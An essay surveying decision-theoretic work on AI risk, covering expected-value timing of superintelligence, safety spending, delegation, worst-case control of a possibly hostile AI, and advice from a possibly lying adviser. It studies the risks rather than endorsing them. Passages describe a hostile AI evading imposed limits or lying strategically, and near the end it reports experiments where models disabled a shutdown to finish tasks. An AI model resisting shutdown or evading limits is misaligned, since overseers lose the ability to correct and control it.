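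A more recent proposal concentrates on preparing governments to decide later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies. They advise governments to build institutional capacity aggressively, because AI could transform society within a decade and its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain (summarised in Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*). Tokson and his opponents could both support some of this. Officials who can test AI systems themselves would be useful whether p is 0.01 or 0.9, and their tests might narrow the range.

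## 2003 to 2026: expected-value calculations about superintelligence and delegation

Governments that prepare to decide later still have to judge how long to wait. Nick Bostrom has twice calculated the expected value of waiting, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and found that a tiny gain in safety justifies an enormous delay. In 2026 he counted only people alive today, and found that waiting more than a few years is rarely worthwhile, even if the risk of extinction is still high.

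### If future people count

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. A civilisation with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and support an immense number of people. He estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if all of them would be ordinary biological humans.

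Extinction would lose all of these lives, while a delay would lose only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed.

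He added that this doesn't hold on a *person-affecting* view, which gives no weight to people who might never exist. Someone with that view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026) calculates that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

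He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would cure ageing and reduce everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

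x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Also, x is the probability of extinction, which may be lower than p, the probability of misalignment.

Even when the risk is below the 97% limit, waiting can be better than launching, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces it to 45%, which gains each person an average of 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years of life. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which loses about 19 years on average, so people should wait. If the risk is already down to 10%, another year reduces it by only one point, which gains 14 years, while the chance of dying first loses about 32, so they should launch.

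The exact rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

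### What changes the best delay

Bostrom then adds three assumptions. He first applies a discount rate of 3%, so a year of life counts for less the further off it is. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and finally that extra years are worth somewhat less to people who already have many.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year |
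|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Diminishing returns to extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The middle column is fairly stable, but in the last column the best delay rises from zero to 29 years and falls back to zero as the assumptions change. The discount rate matters most because nearly all of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting at 3% lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

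Safety work probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, because the fast progress ends at that point. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it.

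Giving priority to the worse off usually shortens the best delay. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Rawls's concern for the worst off went together with maximin, but here the same concern is a reason to gamble sooner. The exception is when life beyond about seventy is thought to add little. The young then have the most to lose, and the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people hold it mainly due to the illness and loneliness of old age, which a successful launch would remove.

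He doesn't recommend any policy based on these results. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempted pause could move the work to military programmes or become a permanent ban.

### Riches and the value of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks a similar question but measures the benefits of AI mainly in consumption, the goods and services people can afford. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

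Americans' choices and government practice imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from the first year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for more wealth, so the loss grows. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

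When people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume *logarithmic utility*, under which every doubling of consumption is worth the same amount. On this assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. Jones also tries a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which makes extra consumption lose its value faster. If a year of life today is worth 6, a year of life with infinite wealth is then worth only 7. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all on either assumption, because the expected loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is 10%.

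In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost logarithmic (1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
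| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate raises it greatly. This is because, in Jones's model, extra wealth soon adds little to people's well-being, but an extra year of life keeps its value.

This explains most of the distance between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 4.9%. On a scale where extinction is 0 and success is 100, as in the handover table, the highest acceptable risk is 100% minus the value of keeping control:

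| Calculation | Value of keeping control | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bostrom, life expectancy only | 3 | 97% |
| Bostrom, with a 3% discount rate | 56 | 44% |
| Jones, 10% growth, almost logarithmic | 65 | 35% |
| Jones, 10% growth, faster diminishing returns (2) | 95 | 4.9% |
| Same, with half the death rate | 71 | 29% |
| Handover table, without partial delegation | 40 | 60% |

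Two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about handing control to AI if one thinks life today is worth 3% of what AI could provide and the other thinks it is worth 95%.

Caring more about the future doesn't always make these calculations more cautious. When Jones discounts the future less, with risk aversion set to 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, but the two consider different choices. Jones's people must adopt the AI now or never, so refusing it deprives all future generations of the benefit. Bostrom considered a delay, after which later generations still get nearly everything.

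### How much to spend on safety

Valuing life highly also makes it worth paying to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

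How much of the $100,000 people should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years and that spending could in principle remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

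Valuing a life at $5 million lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of output, and valuing it at $15 million raises it to 20.2%. Counting future people equal in number to those now alive raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third, it was almost always zero because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

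### When to let an AI decide

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat AI as something people either launch or don't, while Herrmann and colleagues ask which decisions people should delegate to it. Unlike Fudenberg and Liang, who plan for the worst aims an AI might have, Herrmann and colleagues average over the possibilities. In their framework, the case for delegating depends on the AI's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its values, and its *reach*, meaning the problems and options that become available when it acts.

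They begin with accuracy alone, and suppose that the AI wants exactly what the person wants. In their example there are two possible states, a and b, and the person thinks each has a probability of one half. Option 1 pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and option 2 does the reverse. Choosing alone, the person can expect 0 from either. The AI has some evidence about the state, though it isn't certain:

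| True state | AI's probability for a | AI's probability for b | AI expects from option 1 | AI expects from option 2 | AI's choice | Actual payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Option 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Option 2 | 1 |

The AI chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1 and deciding alone is worth 0.

Delegating every decision requires a stronger assurance, which Herrmann and colleagues call *total trust*. A person has total trust in an AI if, whenever she learns that the AI's expected value for some quantity is at least t, her own is also at least t. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, when values are shared, a person should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if she has total trust.

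Anything less is not enough, because any gap in a person's trust in an AI leaves some decision that she would do better to make herself. Suppose the AI is slightly too optimistic about new drugs. When it expects a drug to save at least 1,000 lives, the drug saves 600 on average. If the alternative is a treatment that is certain to save 800, the AI will still choose the drug, which saves 200 fewer lives on average.

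The second step lets the AI's values differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should then be willing to delegate every decision only if, after learning what the AI believes and wants, she would rank the options as it does. They start with a situation in which the AI prefers option B but the person, knowing everything about the AI's beliefs and aims, would prefer A. They then construct a decision between two plans that lead to A and B in that situation and to identical results in all others. The AI picks the plan that leads to B, which is worse for the person in that situation and no better in any other, so she should have kept that decision.

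This is why delegating every kind of decision needs near-perfect alignment. But the theorem requires delegation to be worthwhile for each possible decision separately. People who hand over all their decisions together could lose on a few and still gain on average, so the theorem doesn't rule out a full handover to an imperfect AI. It does imply that they could do better by keeping the decisions on which they and the AI would disagree, if they could tell which those were.

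### Why limited delegation can pay

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a person will be offered a bet on rain, which she thinks is 50% likely. An AI always forecasts either 60% or 40%, but its forecasts are far too cautious, because it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar, the AI will refuse it even when rain is certain, and anyone who knew its forecast would overrule it. The person should still let the AI decide, whatever the bet costs, because she can't do better using her own estimate.

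Possibly misaligned values needn't rule out delegation either. In the two-state example, suppose there is a probability q that the AI's values are the opposite of the person's, in which case it always picks the losing option. Delegating is then worth 1 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 1 − 2q, which is better than 0 as long as q is below one half.

A delegate's greater reach can add to the gains. In another of the paper's examples, Alice faces one of three boxes at random, each with an uncertain payoff, and may open or refuse it. She averages about 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but might also face either of two further boxes that never lose money, and he averages 1.90. Alice would be better off delegating to Bob even if he kept 1 for himself each time. But greater reach can also do harm, since a powerful AI could manipulate people in ways that no human could, or start negotiations with far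 higher stakes than people would have risked.

The framework assumes that both the person and the AI maximise expected utility, but real AI systems may not behave so consistently. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if broad delegation requires so much of an AI whose reasoning is orderly, it must require at least as much of one whose reasoning is obscure. Deep uncertainty is a harder problem for them, as it is for anyone who relies on expected values. If q could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected value of delegating in the two-state example could be anywhere between 0.6 and −0.6.

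### Opposite answers about whose lives count

Suppose the risk is 10% and a year's delay would reduce it to 9%. Bostrom's 2003 reasoning implies that this reduction is worth waiting ten million years for, while his 2026 reasoning implies that it isn't worth waiting even one. Expected-value reasoning can seem useless as a guide when it gives both answers.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its moral starting point, the person-affecting view. One argued that, by the same calculation, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Another pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view might be part of the truth about ethics, but not all of it. He added that people also want their parents to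 live.

A defender of expected value can say that the disagreement is about morality and would remain under any decision rule. Someone using maximin also has to decide whether human extinction is worse than everyone now alive dying of old age. Expected-value arithmetic at least shows how much depends on the answer. In the example, each living person loses a net 17 or so years of expected life if the launch is delayed by a year, but the chance that future people will exist rises by one percentage point. If the population would stay at its present size for the next billion years, the delay is worthwhile for anyone who gives a year of a future person's life at least two millionths of the weight of a year of a present person's. The case for launching at a 10% risk therefore works only if future people count for almost nothing, which few people believe.

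### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Once people count a billion years of future lives, those lives can outweigh everything else. A one in 100 million chance of saving such a future is worth as much as ten guaranteed years of civilisation. People who accept this would have to make almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, and anyone who told them a grand enough story could direct what they do.

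Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that this goes too far for a democratic government, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results also support more spending, even without counting future people. If the chance of disaster is 1% or more, the case for this spending doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

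People can also limit how much any outcome counts. Jones's stronger form of diminishing returns limits the value of each person's consumption, but not the value of having more people. A limit on the total would keep tiny chances of catastrophe from dominating the calculation. If catastrophe could never count for less than −1,000 on the handover table, a one in a million chance of it would change an option's value by only about 0.001. But such a limit implies that, beyond some number, additional lives hardly matter. A strict worst-case floor gives tiny chances of catastrophe even more influence over the decision.

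### False precision

Bostrom calculates waiting times to a tenth of a year for a technology that doesn't exist, and such calculations are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had prevented it from finding the best pauses, some of which were longer than zero. Nobody could have noticed the error from experience, as they might with a faulty weather forecast.

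The usual answer is that the numbers show which assumptions matter. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on specific figures, and Jones's simulations cover a wide range of them. But someone still has to choose the range. Jones drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, and when he raised the upper end to 10%, the average best spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of output. In a version of his model with safety tests, Bostrom gives equal probabilities to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. These are Laplace's equal probabilities again, and they depend in the same way on who chooses the list.

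As with the handover table, it is more convincing to ask whether every credible estimate falls on the same side of the point where the decision changes. If AI would bring only 10% growth and extra consumption loses value at Jones's middle rate, the decision changes at a 4.9% risk of extinction. People whose estimates of that risk range from 10% to 90% could then agree to refuse without settling on a figure. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to 29% and they would disagree again.

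### Outcomes nobody has thought of

An expected-value calculation covers only the outcomes someone puts into it. Bostrom includes two, a long and healthy life and immediate death. He omits an outcome people have already imagined, in which a misaligned AI keeps people alive in misery for centuries. If that outcome is as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability counts about twice as much against launching as a percentage point of extinction risk.

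Philosophers and economists call the failure to foresee some outcomes *unawareness*. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness leaves people who want to do the most good for everyone, including future people, unable to say which actions are better on balance.

DiGiovanni doesn't accept the reply that unforeseen good and bad effects should roughly cancel out, so people can ignore them. He seems right, because this reply treats ignorance as evidence of balance, much as Laplace's rule does.

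A better reply is to value the ability to respond. People who delegate partially can take decisions back when something unexpected happens, while people who have permanently handed over control depend on the AI to respond well. Anyone calculating expected value can raise the payoffs of reversible options to reflect this, but they would also have to defend the size of the increase. Unforeseen outcomes are a problem for worst-case rules too, since nobody can guarantee a floor against an outcome that isn't on the list.

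## 2025 and 2026: worst-case models of delegating to an AI

Herrmann and colleagues averaged over the aims an AI might have when they asked which decisions people should delegate to it. Some economists instead give extra weight to the worst aims it could have. Their models are small, but unlike the handover table, they cover how people could limit an AI's authority and how much of its benefit people would lose under each limit.

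The most detailed of these models is the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang. In it, an AI decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may know which patients would benefit, and its goal is either the same as the hospital's or the exact opposite.

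### Two limits on a hostile AI

The hospital can fix the number of patients the AI treats. It can also restrict the records the AI sees, such as scans, genetic markers and doctors' notes, so that they never identify patients whose chance of harm or benefit is too high. For each set of limits, Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best result, in which the AI is aligned and the records are as useful as the limits allow, and a worst result, in which the AI is hostile and the records suit its purposes. They then combine the two with Hurwicz's rule, giving the worst result weight w.

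In the main example, 4/9 of a group would benefit and w is 5/8. If the group has 900 patients, the treatment would help 400 and harm 500. Treating nobody scores 0.

Suppose the hospital shows the AI everything and tells it to treat 400 people. An aligned AI finds the 400 who would benefit and gains 400. A hostile AI picks 400 of the 500 whom the treatment would harm and loses 400. The score is:

5/8 × (−400) + 3/8 × 400 = −100

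That is −1/9 per patient, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody.

Now suppose the hospital restricts the records so that at least a third of the patients in every subgroup would benefit, and allows only 150 treatments, or 1/6 of the group. The most useful records that meet this limit would single out 150 patients who are certain to benefit. That leaves 750 patients, of whom 250 would benefit. This is exactly a third, so the records couldn't single out any more. An aligned AI therefore gains 150. A hostile AI can do no worse than treat 150 people from a subgroup where only a third benefit. It helps 50, harms 100 and loses 50. The score is:

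5/8 × (−50) + 3/8 × 150 = 25

That is 1/36 per patient, and no other pair of limits scores higher when w is 5/8.

The same arithmetic for other combinations shows that the hospital needs both limits:

| Limits on the AI | Result if aligned | Result if hostile | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | −500 | −162.5 |
| 400 treatments, full records | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| 150 treatments, full records | 150 | −150 | −37.5 |
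| Restricted records, any number of treatments | 150 | −250 | −100 |
| Restricted records, 150 treatments | 150 | −50 | 25 |

It wouldn't help to ask the AI only for each patient's chances and then treat everyone whose reported chance is above one half. A hostile AI could use its reports to choose both how many people receive the treatment and which ones.

Fudenberg and Liang plot each design as a point, with its worst result on one axis and its best on the other. The *risk-reward frontier* is the set of points that no other design beats on both. If the AI sees everything, the frontier is a straight line along which each unit gained from an aligned AI means another unit lost to a hostile one. Changing the number of treatments only moves the hospital along this line. A hospital that gives the worst case more than half the weight should then refuse to delegate, and one that gives it less should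 allow all 400 treatments. Restricting the records improves the trade-off, because the hospital now risks 50 to gain 150.

In the handover table, partial delegation likewise offers a better exchange than full handover does.

### Limiting information in one direction

In the example, the records are allowed to show that a patient is certain to benefit, but not that a patient is certain to be harmed. In a group where the treatment usually fails, the hospital would treat nobody by default, so the AI is useful only for finding the exceptions. Knowing who is certain to be harmed adds little to that search, but it would let a hostile AI choose exactly those patients for treatment.

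If the success rate in every subgroup were also capped at 80%, the score would fall from 25 to less than 4. The hospital would have to allow about 214 treatments to get the most from an aligned AI, which would gain about 129 instead of 150 because some of its treatments would fail. A hostile AI would cause a loss of about 71 instead of 50 because it would treat more people.

In a group where the treatment usually works, the hospital treats everyone by default and the AI identifies the people who should not be treated. This reverses the limits on what the AI can learn. It is allowed to know who would certainly be harmed, but not who would certainly benefit, because a hostile AI would withhold the treatment from those people.

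This advice is more useful than telling an AI as little as possible, but it is hard to follow. To set the limit at a third, the hospital must know that no combination of the AI's inputs identifies a subgroup with a lower success rate. Fudenberg and Liang suggest banning some inputs, making others coarser, or using techniques developed to protect privacy. They leave open how to calculate the limits from real records, and a capable AI might find patterns in those records that the hospital had missed.

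### Where to delegate first

With several groups of patients, the hospital should delegate first where its own default choice is least certain, which means where the success rate is closest to one half. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups, and their formulas imply these cut-offs:

| Age group | Success rate | AI may see everything if w is below | Delegation ends when w reaches |
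|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 to 39 | 4/9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40 to 75 | 7/10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The order depends on how much protection the restriction on records can give. The hospital can't guarantee every subgroup a success rate above the whole group's average. For the over-75s, it can therefore guarantee at best that one in ten of the people treated will benefit, so a hostile AI that treats 100 of them could harm 90. In the youngest group, the tightest restriction would guarantee that about 44 in every 100 benefit, which nearly breaks even.

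As w rises, the hospital also tightens the limits within each group. At w = 0.8 it would still delegate in the youngest group, but the AI could treat only about 51 of the 900 patients.

A hospital that puts full weight on the worst case (w = 1) has no reason to delegate in any group. A hostile AI can always make the result at least as bad as the hospital's default choice, so no design has a worst result better than the default, and the hospital gives no credit for what an aligned AI might achieve. This is maximin again, and it leads to the same refusal as in the handover table. A hospital that gives the best case even a little weight would delegate in groups whose success rates were close enough to one half.

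The rule about starting near one half depends on harm and benefit being the same size. If a failed treatment did nine times as much harm as a successful one did good, the hospital would break even at a success rate of 90%, and its default choice would be least certain there. Many handover decisions could be like this, with a mistake doing far more harm than a success does good. Fudenberg and Liang extend their ordering to unequal payoffs, but they omit groups whose success rates lie between one half and the break-even rate, which in this example means all groups between 50% and 90%.

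### When the AI can get round the limits

In the model, the hospital's limits bind even a hostile AI, which treats exactly the permitted number of people and sees only the records it receives. A more capable hostile AI might obtain the withheld records or falsify the count, while an aligned one continued to obey. The aligned AI would then produce a gain of 150 and the hostile one a loss of 500, for a score of about −256. That is worse than the −162.5 from setting no limits, because the limits would restrict only the aligned AI. The model is therefore a good guide to limits that people can enforce, such as control over a hospital's budget for treatments, but a poor guide to limits on an AI that manages its own security.

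The model also has no permanent losses. The hospital can lose at most one point per patient, and it keeps its authority afterwards. A handover to a misaligned AI could also take away every later choice, and the worst payoff would have to include that loss.

Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge other omissions. Their AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and their hospital decides only once. A real hospital could start with a few patients and learn from the results, at the risk of some early harm. They also assume that the facts turn out badly whenever the AI is hostile, although a hostile AI might happen to have useless records. This assumption makes their worst case worse than misalignment alone would.

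### Taking advice and keeping the decision

People can also make the decision themselves and ask the AI only for advice. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision-maker whose adviser tells the truth if it is aligned and otherwise sends whatever message would hurt her most. She knows the probability p that the adviser is misaligned and how well informed it is.

Her best policy is to believe moderate advice and discount extreme advice. Dworczak and Smolin call the set of reports she takes at face value her *trust region*. If a report falls outside it, she treats the report as if it were at the edge.

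Suppose she has to state the probability that some claim is true and pays a fine equal to the square of her error. She starts at 50%, and an honest adviser's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Solving their equations for this case gives:

| Probability p that the AI is misaligned | Reports to take at face value |
|---:|---|
| 0.5 or more | None |
| 0.4 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.25 | 36% to 64% |
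| 0.1 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.01 | 8% to 92% |

If p is 0.1 and the AI reports a probability of 2%, she should act as if it had reported 24%. Reports below 24% come partly from an aligned AI that believes them and partly from a hostile one that knows the claim is probably true. If the hostile AI spreads its lies as cleverly as it can, those claims are true 24% of the time. Even if p is only 0.01, she should never act as if she were more than about 92% sure.

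She can't adjust like this when she has only two options, such as approving or rejecting an application, and no information of her own. She should then generally follow all the advice or none of it. Suppose approval would gain 1 in half of all cases and lose 3 in the other half. Following an aligned AI gains an average of 0.5, and following a hostile one loses an average of 1.5, so she should follow the advice only if p is below 0.25. If a wrong approval lost 999 times as much as a right one gained, p would have to be below 0.001. A government that asks an AI whether to go ahead with a handover faces a similar choice, and it would need to be very sure the AI was aligned before the advice was useful.

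When a question has many possible answers, advice can be useful even from an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose there are ten equally likely diagnoses and an AI knows the right one. A hostile AI hides the truth best by naming each of the nine wrong diagnoses equally often. If the AI has a 20% chance of being aligned, the diagnosis it names has a 20% chance of being right, compared with 10% for a random guess. The advice becomes worthless only when the chance of alignment falls to 10%.

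The policy also avoids the changes of plan that led people following maxmin expected utility to pay not to read a safety report. In this model, the cautious policy is the best response to one particular way the AI could lie, at least when the number of possible reports is finite. The person can therefore assume that the AI lies in that way, update her beliefs as usual, and still want to follow her plan. Since she can always ignore the advice, hearing it never lowers the result she can guarantee.

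This consistency requires her to have a value for p. In the example with gains of 1 and losses of 3, estimates from 0.2 to 0.8 fall on both sides of the 0.25 limit. Fudenberg and Liang instead require a weight on the worst case, which may be just as hard to agree on.

The adviser also can't do anything except send messages. It can't build trust over years in order to betray it once, or persuade the person to stop checking. Someone who relied on such an AI for long enough might be in the position of Kokotajlo's child king, who formally makes every decision.

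### Data that nobody can collect

Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that even a very intelligent AI could not remove all the uncertainty that makes these rules necessary, because some of it comes from data that are missing for everyone, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

One of their examples is a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If we assume nothing about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people would barely change that range if the same share responded. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that, after adjusting for age and similar traits, people who don't respond resemble those who do.

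A deeper gap in the evidence affects every choice between policies. Nobody can observe how a patient given one treatment would have done on the other, or how a country would have fared under the policy it rejected. An ideal randomised trial can still estimate average effects, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment, but real trials lose participants, and governments rarely assign policies at random.

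To see what this means for delegation, imagine 100 towns. Twenty let an AI run their services and score 90 out of 100 on average, and the other 80 keep human managers and average 50. The towns chose for themselves, so those that delegated may have had better services to begin with. If every town delegated, the 80 that haven't tried it could score anything from 0 to 100. The average for all the towns would then lie between 18 and 98. The same reasoning gives these limits for both policies:

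| Policy for all towns | Lowest average | Highest average | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delegate | 18 | 98 | 42 |
| Keep human managers | 40 | 60 | 58 |

Maximin favours keeping the managers, because the worst case is then 40, compared with 18 under delegation. Minimax regret favours delegating, because the maximum regret from delegating is 60 − 18 = 42, compared with 98 − 40 = 58 from keeping the managers. Data from a million more towns that chose in the same way would not change either result.

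Both rules favour delegating under the extra assumption that towns which haven't tried a policy would score within 20 points of those that have. Delegating would then average at least 74, and keeping the managers at most 54. Dominitz and Manski recommend trying a range of such assumptions, and warn that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but less reason to believe them.

There are no towns to observe for a full handover, so without assumptions its payoff could be anything from 0 to 100. If the only alternative is to keep control, with a certain payoff of 40, the largest regrets are again 60 for keeping control and 40 for full handover. Minimax regret therefore favours handing over everything to an AI about which people know nothing. It would favour keeping control if present life scored above 50. This seems a serious weakness when people have no data, because the answer depends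 entirely on where they place the present between catastrophe and the best possible future.

Dominitz and Manski don't think that a more intelligent being would necessarily prefer one of these rules to another. They see no agreed way to choose, apart from rejecting options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In their view, intelligence matters in drawing up a realistic list of possible states, one that leaves out all the states people know enough to rule out and no others.

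They also predict that AI built along current lines won't do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. Their evidence is that published machine-learning methods mostly fill the gaps by assuming, as pollsters do, that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. This argument is weaker than their point about the data, because an AI doesn't have to use those methods when it reasons about a policy, and it might think of a new kind of evidence, such as tax records for people who won't report their income. But it couldn't work out from the towns' results alone what would have happened if the towns had chosen differently. If that AI also wanted the towns to delegate, they would have to judge its assumptions for themselves.

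### An AI that puts shutdown first

Other researchers apply similar ideas to the AI's own choices, hoping to build one that people could safely rely on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out three requirements for an AI meant to serve a person's preferences.

For an AI to defer to a person, it must first be unsure what she wants. Suppose it has a proposal that she would value at either 10 or −10, with equal probability. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. If the AI asks her and she always judges correctly, she accepts a good proposal and rejects a bad one, so asking is worth 5 on average. If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, asking is still worth 3. But an AI that is certain the proposal is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and, with the same error rate, only 8 from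 asking, so it won't ask. Benavoli and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They also ran 1,000 simulated games, in which an AI that relied on a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to her.

The AI must also allow for *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, a manager may want complaints handled both quickly and fairly. If forced to choose between a faster method and a fairer one, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes she has a single goal would see this as error, which gives it a reason to stop consulting her. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices, asking people which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues would let people reply that neither is better.

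Allowing that reply makes the AI's picture of her more accurate, but it may also leave the AI with little to do. In their model, she keeps the existing arrangement unless the proposal is clearly better, so she wouldn't adopt a method that is much faster but slightly less fair. People who can't rank partial delegation against keeping control would also stay with whichever arrangement they already have. Manski found the same fixed preference for the status quo in governments that follow maximin.

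The third requirement concerns shutdown. An AI that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people switching it off, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to get itself switched off. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the AI value shutting down only when people tell it to. They cite an experiment in which researchers warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown to finish their work.

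It is hard to decide how much obedience should count. If each task is worth up to 10 and obeying is worth 50, an AI with six tasks left could gain up to 60 by disobeying, more than the 50 it would lose. A larger finite bonus has the same problem once enough tasks remain. An infinite bonus would leave the AI unable to rank good work above bad, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8.

Their solution is for the AI to compare options first by whether they obey the instruction, and to consider the value of its work only to break ties. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because they violate the Archimedean principle that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one, so no number of finished tasks can justify disobeying. A strict worst-case floor gives the same absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, and it violates continuity in the same way.

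The title claims that safety "requires" such preferences, which is stronger than the argument supports. A finite bonus would be enough if it exceeded everything the AI could gain by disobeying. Strict priority is necessary only if those gains have no limit, though that may be a sensible assumption for a very capable AI that works indefinitely.

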